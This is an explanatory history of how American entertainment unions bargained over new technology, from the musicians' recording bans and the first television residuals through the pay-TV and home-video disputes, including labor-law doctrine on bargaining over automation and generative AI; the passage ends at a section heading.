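# Organized labor and the deployment of new technology: Hollywood's guilds from television to AI

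## How unions bargain over new technology

American entertainment unions have fought over new technology since the 1940s, when the musicians' union stopped its members from making records because radio stations and jukeboxes were replacing live players. Writers, performers and directors have since bargained, and often struck, over television reruns, videocassettes, cable, streaming and, from 2023, generative artificial intelligence (AI), software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. The three main film and television unions are the Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents screenwriters, the Directors Guild of America (DGA), and SAG-AFTRA, which represents performers and broadcasters. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) bargains with all three on behalf of the studios and streaming services.

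Most of these disputes have been about what a company owes people when a machine replays or replaces their work. Fewer have been about whether a union can decide how a company uses the technology, or stop the company from using it. American labor law treats demands for money and demands for control quite differently.

### Who bargains with whom

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 governs bargaining in most private companies, and a federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), enforces it. Under the act, a bargaining unit is the group of jobs for which one union has the legal right to negotiate. If a majority of the people in the unit choose a union, it becomes the exclusive representative of all of them, including those who voted against it. The employer must then bargain with the union and cannot make separate deals with individuals unless the union's contract allows them.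 Which jobs belong in which unit has changed as new media have arrived.

Screenwriting doesn't fit this scheme well, because few writers stay with one employer for long. They move from show to show with spells of unemployment between, so a contract with one company would protect them for only a few months at a time. The WGA instead negotiates one industry-wide contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), usually every three years. According to Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024), the union represents about 11,500 film and television writers, and the AMPTP represents more than 350 producers, including Amazon, Disney and Netflix.

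Companies that sign the contract, called signatories, must follow it on the productions it covers. A company that has not signed has no obligations to the guild, but it will have trouble hiring experienced people because the guilds forbid their members to work for non-signatories. The contract may not cover all of a signatory's work. A new kind of program may have lower minimums, or none, until the union negotiates terms for it.

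The MBA sets minimum pay. Sanson (2025), in *Disrupted Paydays*, describes three layers of Hollywood pay: minimum rates, or "scale"; any premium an individual negotiates above scale; and residuals, or payments for the reuse of finished work. Studios send residuals to the guilds, which pass them on to members. On a successful show, residuals can make up 25 to 40 percent of a person's annual pay. Scale matters a great deal to ordinary members. Brookings reported that half of television writers had recently been earning the contract minimum, up from a third in the 2013–14 season. The minimum also depends on the task. A rewrite of a film script pays little more than a quarter of what an original screenplay pays, so if software produces the first draft, most of the fee depends on whether the contract classifies the person who fixes it as the writer of an original screenplay or of a rewrite.

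The three unions negotiate separately, often within months of one another, and the AMPTP tends to offer the others the terms of the first settlement. This practice, called pattern bargaining, saves time but limits what a union that settles late can get. The pattern does not always hold. In 2023 the directors and then the writers accepted increases in minimum pay of 5, 4 and 3.5 percent over three years, while the performers, who settled last after their own strike, got 7 percent in the first year.

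### What an employer must negotiate

The act obliges employers and unions to bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment," which lawyers call mandatory subjects. Neither side has to concede anything, but an employer who changes a mandatory term without bargaining first commits an unfair labor practice, and the NLRB can order the employer to reverse the change. Either side may also hold out on a mandatory subject until talks deadlock and then apply economic pressure, such as a strike.

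Other lawful matters are permissive subjects. The parties may discuss such a matter and put it in an enforceable contract, but neither may insist on it to the point of deadlock, as Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981). A union that strikes to win a permissive demand therefore breaks the law. Permissive terms are weaker even after a union has won them. In spring 2026 the NLRB decided a case that Dallas–Fort Worth musicians had brought over changes to their contract. It found that the employer did not commit an unfair labor practice by rewriting the rules for electing the players' committee, the union's on-site representative, because those rules were not a mandatory subject. Musicians in that position must go to arbitration or sue for breach of contract.

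Two U.S. Supreme Court cases mainly determine how far mandatory bargaining extends to a company's own plans. The first, *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1964), involved a factory in Emeryville, California. Four days before the maintenance workers' contract expired in 1959, the company told their union that it would give all the maintenance work to an outside contractor and that negotiating a new contract would be pointless. It expected to save about $225,000 a year, largely through lower benefits, tighter schedules and stricter work quotas. The Court held that the company should have bargained first, and upheld an order to reinstate the workers with back pay. It ruled on narrow grounds. The contractor's employees did the same work in the same plant, the company had invested no capital, and it made the change to cut labor costs, which unions and employers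 were used to negotiating.

In the 1981 case, the Court sided with a New York cleaning company that had given up a contract with a Brooklyn nursing home after a dispute over its fee. The company had dismissed the 35 or so people who worked there without negotiating with their newly elected union. Blackmun sorted management decisions into three groups. Employers need not bargain over choices about advertising, product design or finance, which affect employment only remotely. They must bargain over the order of layoffs, production quotas and work rules, which are almost entirely about employment. The third group is decisions that eliminate jobs for reasons unrelated to the employment relationship, such as closing part of a business. Bargaining over these is mandatory only if its benefit to labor relations outweighs its burden on the business. The Court found that the closure did not meet this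 test, partly because management may need speed and secrecy, and partly because a union could use compulsory talks to cause delay.

The cleaning company still had to bargain over the effects of its decision. Lawyers therefore distinguish decision bargaining, over whether to take an action, from effects bargaining, over matters such as severance pay, transfers and notice. The NLRB applied the distinction again in 2026 to Forepeak Steel, which was free to shut down but had to bargain over the effects on its workers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026). Effects bargaining can be worth substantial money to workers, but the union enters it after the employer has already decided whether to act.

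### Where a decision to adopt technology falls

Neither ruling dealt with machines. Blackmun wrote that the Court took no view on automation, which would have to be judged on the facts of each case. Justice Potter Stewart had written earlier, in a separate *Fibreboard* opinion joined by two other justices, that investment in labor-saving machinery lay at "the core of entrepreneurial control" and that employers had no duty to bargain over it. The 1981 majority quoted his opinion with approval, although it was not the Court's holding in *Fibreboard*.

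Since then, the usual question has been whether the employer acted to cut labor costs or to change the nature or direction of the business. In one of the few cases to apply that question to automation, a federal appeals court held in 2003 that a cinema chain should have bargained before eliminating its projectionists' jobs. The chain blamed technology, but it had installed the automated equipment years earlier, and the court concluded that its motive was to cut labor costs.

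An employer that replaces people with AI can usually give both reasons. Kyriakoudes (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Creative Professions Is the New Subcontracting*, argues that replacing a unionized creative workforce with AI is analogous to Fibreboard's subcontracting, and so is a mandatory subject of bargaining. The analogy is strongest where a company rents software to do the same job for less, because the company then makes no large investment and enters no new line of business. It is much weaker where a studio uses AI to make something its staff never made. Stewart's remark about machinery counts against the analogy in both cases.

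The NLRB has yet to rule on a layoff caused by AI. It had a chance in May 2025, when SAG-AFTRA filed a charge against Llama Productions, the signatory company for the video game *Fortnite*, for using an AI version of Darth Vader's voice without notice or bargaining. According to an unconfirmed report, Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025), the union had dropped the charge by the end of July. Its members had approved a new video-game contract with AI terms three weeks earlier.

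Technology that monitors workers is an easier case, because discipline and work rules are plainly mandatory subjects of bargaining. In September 2025, an NLRB judge found that a construction firm had broken the law by putting cameras in its vehicles without bargaining, according to Bloomberg Law's *Company Must Bargain Over Security Cameras, NLRB Judge Says* (2025). Marvin Kaplan, a former NLRB chairman who now advises employers, said in Jackson Lewis' *When AI Sets the Bargaining Table* (2026), an episode of his law firm's podcast, that a unionized company must bargain before using AI in ways that affect working conditions. That is a notable concession from the management side, but most of his examples were about scheduling, evaluation and discipline, where few employers would dispute the duty to bargain.

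A company may also argue that the union has already agreed to let it act alone. Many contracts contain a management-rights clause, which reserves certain decisions to the employer, but employers and unions dispute how specific the clause must be. In December 2024, the NLRB returned to a strict test in *Endurance*, under which an employer may act alone only if the union has clearly and unmistakably given up its right to bargain on that issue (OnLabor, 2024). Under the looser test of the previous five years, an employer could act alone on anything within the contract's plain language. Kaplan has seen few contracts that mention AI, and he warns employers against relying on a general clause while the strict test stands.

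The stricter test now in force may not last. In *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, NLRB general counsel Crystal Carey (2026) told regional offices in August that she wants the looser test back. She also plans to challenge two 2023 decisions that limit employers' ability to justify unilateral changes by a long practice of making similar ones. Her memorandum does not mention AI, but if she succeeds, a vague clause about "methods of production" could be enough for a company to bring in AI without bargaining over the decision. Republicans now hold a 3–1 majority on the Board, and the law firm Jackson Lewis thought shifts in her direction were possible, but existing precedent binds until the Board changes it.

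Stewart wrote in 1964 that Congress might one day give unions far more control over such decisions, but it has not done so. In November 2026 the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* urged Congress to start with the PRO Act, a long-stalled bill that would make organizing and striking easier.

### Four things a union can win

The simplest demand is payment when a company uses the technology, and residuals are the standard example. Payment is a form of wages, so the employer clearly must discuss it. Sanson notes that residuals have figured in nearly every talent strike because each new market raises the question of which formula applies.

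Coverage brings the new work under the union's contract, so that a series made for a streaming service, for example, carries guild minimums and health contributions. The law gives unions less help with coverage. Employers must bargain over the assignment of work that members already do, but the boundaries of the bargaining unit are a permissive subject of bargaining, so a union cannot lawfully strike to change them.

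Rules on use allow the technology but limit what the company may do with it. The WGA's 2023 contract, for instance, bars a company from requiring a writer to use generative AI. Refusal keeps the technology out of some or all of the work, as the East Coast longshoremen's contract does with fully automated port equipment. Refusal can also be a bargaining tactic, and a union that demands a ban may well settle for a fee. The musicians who refused to record in 1942, for example, wanted to be paid.

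Old surveys of contracts give some idea of what employers concede. A Department of Labor study that the Supreme Court cited in *Fibreboard* found limits on subcontracting in 378 of 1,687 agreements. In 1981 Justice Blackmun observed that clauses giving unions a part in decisions about the scope of the business were relatively rare, and that clauses on notice and effects were more common. He counted that rarity as a reason not to make bargaining over such decisions compulsory, which is somewhat circular, since employers had little incentive to grant what the law did not require them to discuss.

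### How a strike hurts a studio

Contracts normally forbid strikes while they are in force, so a union has the most bargaining power when its contract expires. Studios earn money from finished programs delivered on time. A writers' strike shuts down daily talk shows at once, disrupts series when the completed scripts run out, and affects films months or years later. A performers' strike stops most filming immediately and keeps stars from publicizing finished work. During the 2023 strike, Warner Bros. moved *Dune: Part Two* from November to the following March. Stopping a series partway through production is expensive because the studio has already spent money on sets and crews and has nothing to sell.

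Strikers lose income during a strike, so the outcome depends on who can wait longer. Studios prepare by buying scripts early and hurrying productions through before the contract expires, as they did ahead of the 2001 deadlines. Networks can fill their schedules with reruns, reality shows and foreign programs. Streaming services can wait even longer, because subscribers pay by the month and can watch a large library, much of it the strikers' own earlier work. If software could write or perform well enough to put on the air, studios would never run out of new material during a strike, so AI threatens the unions' ability to strike effectively as well as their members' jobs.

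### When a gain lasts

One test of a union's gain is whether it survives beyond the current contract. The AMPTP can ask for any term back at the next negotiation, so a clause counts for more if it has survived rounds in which the union was weak. It also matters whether a term is mandatory or permissive, because when a contract expires, the employer must leave most mandatory terms in place until the two sides reach a new agreement or deadlock, but it can drop permissive terms.

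The other test is whether the term kept its value as the market changed. A residual can stay in the contract for decades while the business it applies to shrinks. Writers used to collect when a studio sold a show to another channel, and Brookings describes how streaming services undercut that income by keeping shows on their own platforms indefinitely. A residual's value also depends largely on its formula. Inflation erodes a fixed sum, while a percentage of the distributor's gross (all the money a distributor receives for a title in a market, before costs) grows with sales but yields nothing once the audience has gone elsewhere. Rules on use also depend on the union being able to find out when a company breaks them.

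## Recorded music and television reruns, 1942–1960

### The musicians stop recording

Many American musicians lost their jobs in the 1920s and 1930s as movie theaters replaced their orchestras with soundtracks and radio stations played records. The musicians had no legal claim on these recordings because the Copyright Act of 1909 gave composers, but not performers, a right in mechanical reproductions of their music, as the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022), a charity that grew out of the musicians' dispute with the record companies, explains in its own history. To get anything from the record companies, musicians had to rely on their union, the American Federation of Musicians (AFM).

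The AFM first tried to control how other people used records. *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953) traces this effort to 1938, when the union began licensing recording companies so that it could make them restrict records to noncommercial purposes. A court held that the union could not enforce the restriction. Meanwhile, James Petrillo, who ran the Chicago branch, had kept his members out of recording studios for 18 months, which cost them about $250,000 in wages. He became national president in 1940 and worked to stop companies from getting music without the union. He brought in the solo instrumentalists, who had belonged to another union, and tried to unionize the Boston Symphony, the only major orchestra that remained nonunion. When the AFM threatened to withdraw RCA Victor's license, the company stopped recording the orchestra.

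AFM members stopped making records on August 1, 1942. Petrillo claimed that recording was ruining the jobs of 60 percent of the membership, according to *The Silence Was Deafening*, an article in Allegro, the magazine of the union's New York City branch. He told the union's 1942 convention that recording could continue if the companies guaranteed that people would play the records only at home or in the armed forces. His real target was radio. Stations bought only about 1 percent of all records, by Leiter's figures, but music filled nearly three quarters of airtime and less than half of it was live. Petrillo wanted the stations that could afford it to hire more staff musicians.

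In February 1943, six months into the ban, the union changed its demand and proposed that record companies pay a fee on each record into a fund to relieve unemployment among musicians. The companies refused to pay for the benefit of people they had never employed.

The record companies could hold out because they had stockpiled recordings before the deadline. They also pressed reissues, recorded singers with vocal backing until Petrillo warned the singers off, and tried harmonicas and ocarinas, which the union's rules did not cover. A wartime shortage of shellac, the resin in the discs, also limited how many records they could press. In a Gallup poll in the summer of 1942, 73 percent favored legal action to stop Petrillo and 12 percent opposed it. The Justice Department sued under the antitrust laws, but the courts ruled that this was a labor dispute and refused to intervene. The union then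 told the National War Labor Board, the wartime agency for settling strikes, that there was no labor dispute, but the Board took the case anyway.

Decca Records gave in first, in September 1943, and most of the smaller companies followed. Columbia and RCA Victor held out for another year because they had ties to the CBS and NBC radio networks, which might have faced the same demand. In June 1944 the Board ordered the musicians back to work and told the two sides to negotiate contributions to a fund. Petrillo refused. In October he also refused President Franklin Roosevelt's request to end the ban, though he had once said publicly that he would lift it if the president asked. He argued that most companies had signed by then and that he would not give the holdouts better terms. Roosevelt took no further action, since the ban was not seriously hurting the war effort.

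Competition ended the strike. Once the government released more shellac, Decca could sell all the new songs its rivals could not record. The violinist Jascha Heifetz also ended his exclusive contract with RCA Victor. Columbia and RCA Victor settled in November 1944, more than 27 months after the strike began.

The companies agreed to pay from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a two-dollar one, and a percentage on more expensive records. The Motion Picture Herald (1944), a trade paper, called it the first time an American company had paid a union a fee on each manufactured item. The union no longer demanded that records be played only at home. The fund collected about $4.5 million, which the union divided among its roughly 700 local branches for free public concerts. Musicians who had lost work to records could now earn something from record sales, but they had no more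 say than before over what radio stations played.

### Congress limits both control and payment

The U.S. Congress (1946) responded with the Lea Act, which applied only to broadcasting. The act made it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, to coerce a station into hiring more people than it needed, paying a fee for using recordings, or paying a second fee for rebroadcasting a program. It also forbade anyone to force a station to limit its use of recordings, as Petrillo had hoped to do. In *United States v. Petrillo* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the clause on unneeded employees but left open whether prosecutors could apply it to peaceful picketing. Congress did not repeal the act until December 1980, according to Counsel Stack's *47 U.S.C. § 506*, an entry in a legal database. Until then, the musicians' union risked prosecution if it used a strike to keep records off the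 air.

The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 also threatened the fund. One section barred employers from paying their employees' representatives, with exceptions such as welfare funds that employers and workers ran jointly. Congress had in mind funds that union officials could spend as they liked, and the AFM's was one. The companies stopped paying at the end of 1947, and the musicians stopped recording again on January 1, 1948.

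This ban lasted until mid-December. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York described the outcome in *Shapiro v. Rosenbaum* (1959), its ruling on lawsuits by record company shareholders who wanted to stop the payments. The union drafted a plan to send the money to an independent trustee. The companies would not sign until the Attorney General, the Labor Department and Senator Robert Taft, the main author of the 1947 act, had all found the plan lawful. The companies chose the trustee, Samuel Rosenbaum, a Philadelphia lawyer who had earlier bargained against the AFM for radio stations, and Petrillo approved him over the telephone.

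The resulting Music Performance Trust Fund paid union rates to musicians, whether or not they were union members, for playing at free public events. No union representative could serve as trustee. The AFM's branches could recommend concerts, mainly because the civic groups Rosenbaum approached did not want the work, but he made the decisions. The court found that he was independent of the union and that the payments were therefore legal.

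According to the same ruling, the companies paid more than $23 million into the fund in ten years. Rosenbaum had distributed nearly $16 million of it in more than 1.35 million payments, an average of slightly less than $12 each. Wolf, in *Who Paid for All those Free Concerts*, reports that Rosenbaum liked to call the fund the largest employer of musicians in the country, and by head count he may have been right. But the fund offered an occasional evening's pay rather than the steady work that theater orchestras had provided.

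### The recording players object

The musicians who made the records got none of the royalty. Leiter (1953) found that they had complained very little during the first ban. By the late 1950s, however, many were furious. Jay Berliner, a session player, set out their case in Allegro's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), a reply to an article praising Petrillo as a hero. He wrote that recording musicians spent a third of the 1940s on strike, when their own union forbade them to work, and then saw the royalties go to small-town players who mostly earned their living in other trades.

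Berliner also describes a 1951 agreement that required television producers to pay 5 percent of a show's budget into the trust fund before they could hire any musicians, and the same again if they reused the show. By 1955, he writes, 80 percent of those shows were using recorded music from overseas. Berliner writes angrily, and producers may have had other reasons for buying cheap foreign music. Still, any union that charges for a technology faces the problem he describes. The fee fell on producers who hired live musicians, which gave them a reason to use recordings instead.

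In 1958 a group of Los Angeles players led by the trumpeter Cecil Read broke away from the AFM, formed the Musicians Guild of America and won the right to bargain for television musicians. The new guild gave up the 5 percent fee in return for a guarantee of at least one recording session for every 13 episodes. The AFM, under a new president, won the musicians back in 1961 by agreeing to give half of the trust fund money to those who had played on the records. It also set up a pension plan for freelance musicians and gave members the right to vote on their contracts.

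The recording players' half later became the Sound Recording Special Payments Fund, which sends each player a yearly check based on their union sessions in the previous five years. Its income has changed with the way people buy music. According to Allegro's *Cracking the Digital Code* (2009), a million CDs by the country singer Carrie Underwood would bring the fund about $30,000, while a million downloads of one of her songs would bring it about $3,850.

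The concert fund fared worse for a time. In 2004 it sponsored 11,000 performances and paid musicians $10 million, according to AFM Local 655's *A Brief History of the Music Performance Fund*. By 2009 it was running out of money because it received royalties on physical records but not on downloads. Wolf writes that a new agreement that included streaming rescued the fund, and that its budget has since grown fivefold from its lowest point. The Music Performance Trust Fund's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists 4,728 performances and $4.57 million in grants. Three companies supplied about 97 percent of the record industry's contributions.

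The royalty has lasted about 80 years, through two strikes, a federal ban on its original form and the near disappearance of the product it was based on, but it has lost much of its value. The fund's grants in 2024–25 were only about twice its average yearly income in the 1950s, while prices have risen many times over. The money recovered only after the union renegotiated what counted as a sale. The union's attempt to limit the use of records lasted only until the first settlement.

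### Why pay twice for the same work?

Writers and actors faced a similar problem when television arrived. A filmed program could run again at almost no cost, and the studios owned thousands of old movies that could fill a schedule. The guilds argued that each rerun took the place of a new program that would have employed somebody. The Writers Guild of America (2022) still gives this as the original reason for residuals in its guide for members.

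The argument became more urgent as the studio system broke up. Sanson describes how the studios, forced by antitrust action to sell their theaters, cut production and released writers and actors from long-term contracts. A freelancer who needs the next job may lose a good deal when an old film goes on television, while someone on a yearly salary loses little. Actors also worried that audiences might tire of faces they saw too often, and that television, which then had little prestige, might damage their reputations.

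The studios argued that they had already paid for the work. They owed a writer or an actor the agreed fee even if the film lost money, so they saw no reason to pay again when it later made some. The guilds could reply that the fee had been set for theatrical showings, at a time when nobody expected any other use. That is convincing for films made before television. It is weaker for later ones, since both sides then knew that a film might be broadcast and could have bargained for a higher fee at the start. Unlike a higher initial fee, a residual lets the two sides share the uncertainty about which films will still be wanted in ten years, because the studio pays extra only for those that are.

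The argument about lost jobs also does not quite fit the residuals that came out of it. If a rerun takes a job from a writer, the person harmed is whoever would have written the new program, but the residual goes to the writer of the old one. The musicians' fund followed the argument more closely, and for that reason the companies objected to paying strangers and the recording musicians objected to working for strangers' benefit. Residuals avoided both complaints because each employer paid people it had hired, but they do little for a writer who cannot get hired.

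The studios and guilds also disagreed over how to calculate payments for films shown on television. The studios offered to pay only once a film had made a profit, while the guilds wanted a percentage of the gross, according to Bedrossian's *Securing the Future*, a history published by the directors' guild. The difference matters because the studio does the accounting. Sanson notes that a share of net profits rarely pays anything, whereas a license fee is a single figure that is hard to dispute.

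### The first residuals, 1953

The Screen Writers Guild, a forerunner of the WGA, struck the Alliance of Television Film Producers for 13 weeks in 1953 and won the first residuals for programs made for television, covering up to five reruns. According to the Writers Guild of America East's *History of WGA Contract Negotiations and Gains*, the guild also won minimum pay, control over who received credit on television shows, a ban on asking writers to work without a promise of payment, and additional fees for a program's creator when the producer made a sequel. Performers had also negotiated rerun payments by the mid-1950s.

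Writers were paid for only five reruns, although a popular series could run many more times. The guild took until 1970 to roughly double the number of paid reruns and until 1977 to remove the limit, which it did after a strike vote but without a strike.

Rerun payments to writers are fixed sums rather than a share of sales. Each rerun pays a percentage of a base amount, which the guild raises in its regular negotiations. In 2022 the base for a one-hour network drama with a single credited writer was $24,558. A prime-time repeat on a major network paid the full base. When local stations bought the show, the second broadcast paid 40 percent, or about $9,800, and the rate then fell in steps to 5 percent from the thirteenth broadcast on. Fixed payments protect writers when a studio sells a show cheaply, and they keep their value as long as the guild keeps raising the base, but they give writers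 no share of the gain when a show sells for a high price.

The 1953 residual survived every later negotiation and became more generous in most of them. But since July 2020, most network shows newly sold to local stations have paid the writer 2 percent of the company's receipts instead of a sum for each rerun. Writers still have the right to be paid for reruns, but the formula that made those payments predictable is gradually being replaced.

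### The strikes of 1960

Films were still outside the system at the end of the 1950s. A moratorium had kept new films off television since 1948 while the guilds and the studios argued over payment. Unlike the musicians' ban, the moratorium let studios go on making films and hiring actors and writers. But the studios had a growing stock of films they could not sell to broadcasters, which presumably gave them a reason to settle.

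The writers struck in January 1960. The Screen Actors Guild (SAG), which later became part of SAG-AFTRA, joined them on March 7 after 83 percent of its voting members approved a strike. The guild had asked Ronald Reagan, the future U.S. president, to return as its president and lead the negotiations. The actors' walkout stopped work on eight feature films, according to Time. It was the first time the two guilds had been on strike together.

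The actors settled after six weeks, on April 18. They got residuals for television showings of films that started production after January 31, 1960. The studios also agreed to contribute an extra 5 percent of film and television salaries to pensions and health insurance, Snopes reports, citing *Variety*. The actors gave up residuals on all their earlier work in exchange for a lump sum, which paid for the guild's first pension and health plan. SAG-AFTRA gives the sum as $2.25 million, while National Geographic and several other accounts put it at $2.65 million.

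The writers stayed on strike until June 12, about 22 weeks. They won 1.2 percent of the license fee when a studio licensed a film to television, a pension plan of their own, and coverage under the industry's health insurance. They also replaced the fixed rerun payments for television programs with a 4 percent royalty on reruns at home and abroad. In 1961 the directors reached a similar agreement on films without a strike, and it also created a pension plan.

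### What 1.2 percent pays

Suppose that a studio licenses a film made in 1961 to a television network for $500,000. The writers' share is 1.2 percent of that, or $6,000. If one person wrote the whole script and has the sole "written by" credit, all of it goes to that person. If one writer has credit for the story and another for the screenplay, the guild's present rules give a quarter to the first and three quarters to the second:

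| Credit | Share of the residual | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 25% | $1,500 |
| Screenplay | 75% | $4,500 |
| Total | 100% | $6,000 |

A writer who worked on the script but received no credit gets nothing. If the studio later licenses the film to another broadcaster for $100,000, the credited writers get another $1,200, and they continue to receive a share of each later license fee.

Now suppose the film is still $800,000 short of earning back its costs when the network buys it. The writers would still receive $6,000 under the rule the guild won, but nothing under the rule the studios wanted, because the sale reduces the loss without producing a profit. For a film that did poorly in theaters but found an audience on television, whether payments were based on gross or profit could easily matter more than the percentage.

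At 1.2 percent, the residual was probably never large enough to protect new jobs by making the reuse of old films expensive. It has lasted as a source of income, however. The guild's 2022 guide, published more than 60 years after the strike, still lists 1.2 percent of the distributor's gross for films on free television, and the same rate for several markets that did not exist in 1960. Because the residual is a percentage, payments rose with license fees, and no later negotiation had to adjust the rate for inflation.

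The 4 percent royalty on television programs did not last nearly as long. In 1966 the writers went back to fixed payments, which now also covered foreign broadcasts. Both terms were percentages and came out of the same strike, so a percentage formula does not guarantee that a gain will last.

### The films the actors gave up

Many actors disliked the settlement, especially those who had already done their best-known work. Studios could immediately sell their pre-1960 films to television, and the people in them would get nothing from the sales. Mickey Rooney and Bob Hope were among the critics and believed that the guild could have won payments for the older films, according to Common Dreams (2023). Some suspected Reagan of giving way under pressure from MCA, the agency that represented him, which was eager for the strike to end. LAist's *How the SAG Strike of 1960 Foreshadowed Hollywood's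 Current Battle* quotes a memoir in which James Garner, a guild vice president during the strike, wrote scornfully of Reagan's leadership.

The members approved the deal by a large majority, according to The Conversation's *How Ronald Reagan led the 1960 actors' strike*, and there was a reasonable case for it. Six weeks without work had been hard on people who lived from job to job, and the guild was struggling to maintain momentum. Residuals on old films would have gone mostly to actors with many credits, whereas a pension and health plan could help members who had never been stars. Reagan had also secured the principle of residuals for all future films.

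The writers' experience also counts against the critics. They held out eight weeks longer than the actors, and generally received residuals only on films produced from June 13, 1960, the day after their strike ended. This suggests that Reagan's supposed weakness was not the main obstacle to winning residuals on older films. It does not prove that those residuals were out of reach, since the actors had already conceded the point and the studios had little reason to offer the writers more. But the studios were being asked to reopen contracts they had already fulfilled, for finished films they would still own however long a strike lasted.

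The trade looks better than it did to Rooney and Hope if it is judged by whether it lasted. A lump sum cannot grow with the market as a percentage does, and the studios kept whatever the older films went on to earn. But the guild used the money to start a plan that continuing contributions from salaries would support, so the benefit did not end when the original payment ran out. The actors in the older films gave up income from their own work to help pay for a plan that covered everyone.

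## Pay television and home video, 1971–1988

In the early 1970s the guilds extended the 1960 formula to two markets that barely existed, winning a percentage of what studios would earn from videocassettes and from pay television, for which viewers pay a separate fee. Sony did not release its Betamax home recorder until late 1975, so the studios gave up very little at the time. About ten years later, when cassettes were earning substantial revenue, the two sides found they disagreed about which revenue the percentage applied to.

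### When the guilds won the percentage

The guilds' histories give different dates for the first residuals from pay television and home video. Bedrossian dates the directors' to 1971. For the writers, the Writers Guild of America guide to residuals also gives 1971, but the Writers Guild of America East lists the percentage among the gains of a 1973 strike. The earlier date is probably right for the first payments. The guide tells members which work earns what, so its dates have practical consequences, and the payroll firm Entertainment Partners also uses 1971 as its cutoff when it explains residuals on older films and shows. The 1973 contract may have confirmed or improved the terms. The actors' date is less certain, though the payroll firm's cutoff suggests 1971 for them too. By the mid-1980s, actors were receiving 3.6 percent, three times the writers' 1.2 percent.

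The 1973 strike was mainly about other issues. It lasted 16 weeks, from early March to late June, according to New York Times headlines listed by Television Obscurities. One headline reported that the guild wanted almost a fourfold increase in wages. The writers gained their own health fund and more rules on employing writers who also work as producers.

### The strikes of 1980 and 1981

By 1980 the guilds could see that cassettes and pay television might become important. The Screen Actors Guild and the American Federation of Television and Radio Artists demanded 12 percent of the gross from these markets and a 40 percent rise in minimum pay (Osofsky and Schneiderman, 1981, *New California Gold Rush Sags*). Their 65,000 members walked out in late July. The strike stopped work on films such as *Stripes* and *On Golden Pond*, and kept viewers of the soap opera *Dallas* waiting to learn who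 had shot its main character.

The two sides reached a tentative deal on video in late September and a full agreement in principle on October 23, about 13 weeks after the walkout, though later press reports gave the strike's length as 10 or 11 weeks. CAFE's *The Video Future Is So Huge* gives the agreed rate as 4.5 percent, with payments on cassettes and discs beginning only after 100,000 copies because the market was new. This rate presumably covered programs made for the new markets, since actors were still receiving 3.6 percent when existing films came out on cassette several years later.

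The strike badly hurt people who had no stake in its outcome. Lorimar, which produced *Dallas*, laid off 900 of its 1,100 employees, and about 45,000 caterers, drivers, hair stylists and others lost their jobs. Most of the strikers were poor, with nine in ten members of the Screen Actors Guild earning less than $10,000 a year.

The musicians' union struck the film and television producers in the same summer. It wanted its members to be paid when television shows were rerun, as actors and writers already were. The musicians went back to work early in 1981 without winning those payments. Producers could buy recorded music elsewhere, as they had in the 1950s, but they couldn't easily replace a show's cast partway through a season.

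The writers struck in April 1981 for terms like the actors' and stayed out for 13 weeks. The strike delayed the networks' fall season, and some September shows did not appear until November. The guild won terms for programs made for pay television. It also replaced the fixed payments for television programs rerun on basic cable, then a tiny market, with 1.2 percent of the distributor's gross.

### A percentage of what?

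The dispute over cassettes arose from the way studios first sold them. A studio would license a film to an independent video company, which made and sold the tapes and paid the studio 20 percent of the revenue, as ArtsJournal's *Universal Settles Over ‘Best Little Whorehouse In Texas’ Home Video Royalties* explains. The studio then shared that 20 percent with everyone who had a claim on the film's earnings. Calculating a residual on a fifth of the wholesale revenue was reasonable because that was all the studio received.

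By 1981, Warner, Paramount, Columbia, Disney and Universal's parent company, MCA, had opened their own video divisions. The studios still counted only 20 percent of the revenue when they calculated residuals, although the other 80 percent now went to a division of the same company. They called the 20 percent the "producer's gross" and treated the rest as the distributor's, to cover the cost of making and selling tapes. The guilds argued that the studio was now the distributor, so the residual percentage should apply to the distributor's gross, meaning all the wholesale receipts.

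Suppose that a studio sells a cassette wholesale for $50. The writers' share depends almost entirely on the base:

| Formula | Base | Rate | Payment | Share of wholesale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers' reading of the 1970s clause | $50 | 1.2% | 60 cents | 1.2% |
| Studios' reading of the same clause | $10 | 1.2% | 12 cents | 0.24% |
| Mid-1980s settlement, first $1 million of producer's gross | $10 | 1.5% | 15 cents | 0.3% |
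| Mid-1980s settlement, after that | $10 | 1.8% | 18 cents | 0.36% |

The settlement raised the rate by a quarter, and by half once the producer's gross passed $1 million, but it left the writers with only 25 to 30 percent of what they had claimed. A producer's gross of $1 million corresponds to $5 million in wholesale receipts, or 100,000 cassettes at $50 each. People in the industry usually call the whole formula "0.3 percent."

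Both guilds' contracts confirm these figures. The Writers Guild of America's *Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2020) sets the rates at 1.5 and 1.8 percent. It defines the producer's gross as 20 percent of worldwide wholesale receipts when the company or an affiliate is the distributor, and as all the fees the company receives from the distributor when that firm is unrelated. The Directors Guild of America's *Supplemental Markets* (2020), a chapter of the directors' contract, has the same rates and base. It splits the 15 cents due on a $50 cassette into 10 for the director, three for the pension plan, and two shared by the production manager and assistant directors.

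Pay television shows what the cassette clause might have been worth with a larger base. The pay television terms came out of the same early bargaining, and both contracts still set the rate at 1.2 percent, but they apply it to all of the distributor's receipts. If the distributor hires another firm to license the film to pay channels, the contracts count what that firm receives, so the studio can't shrink the base by adding a middleman. Writers therefore get 60 cents of every $50 that a film earns from pay television, four times their share of receipts from the first cassettes. The companies have never conceded the principle of extra payment, however, and both contracts reserve their right to argue in future that pay television has become part of a film's primary market and that they owe nothing extra for it.

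### The guilds accept the studios' base

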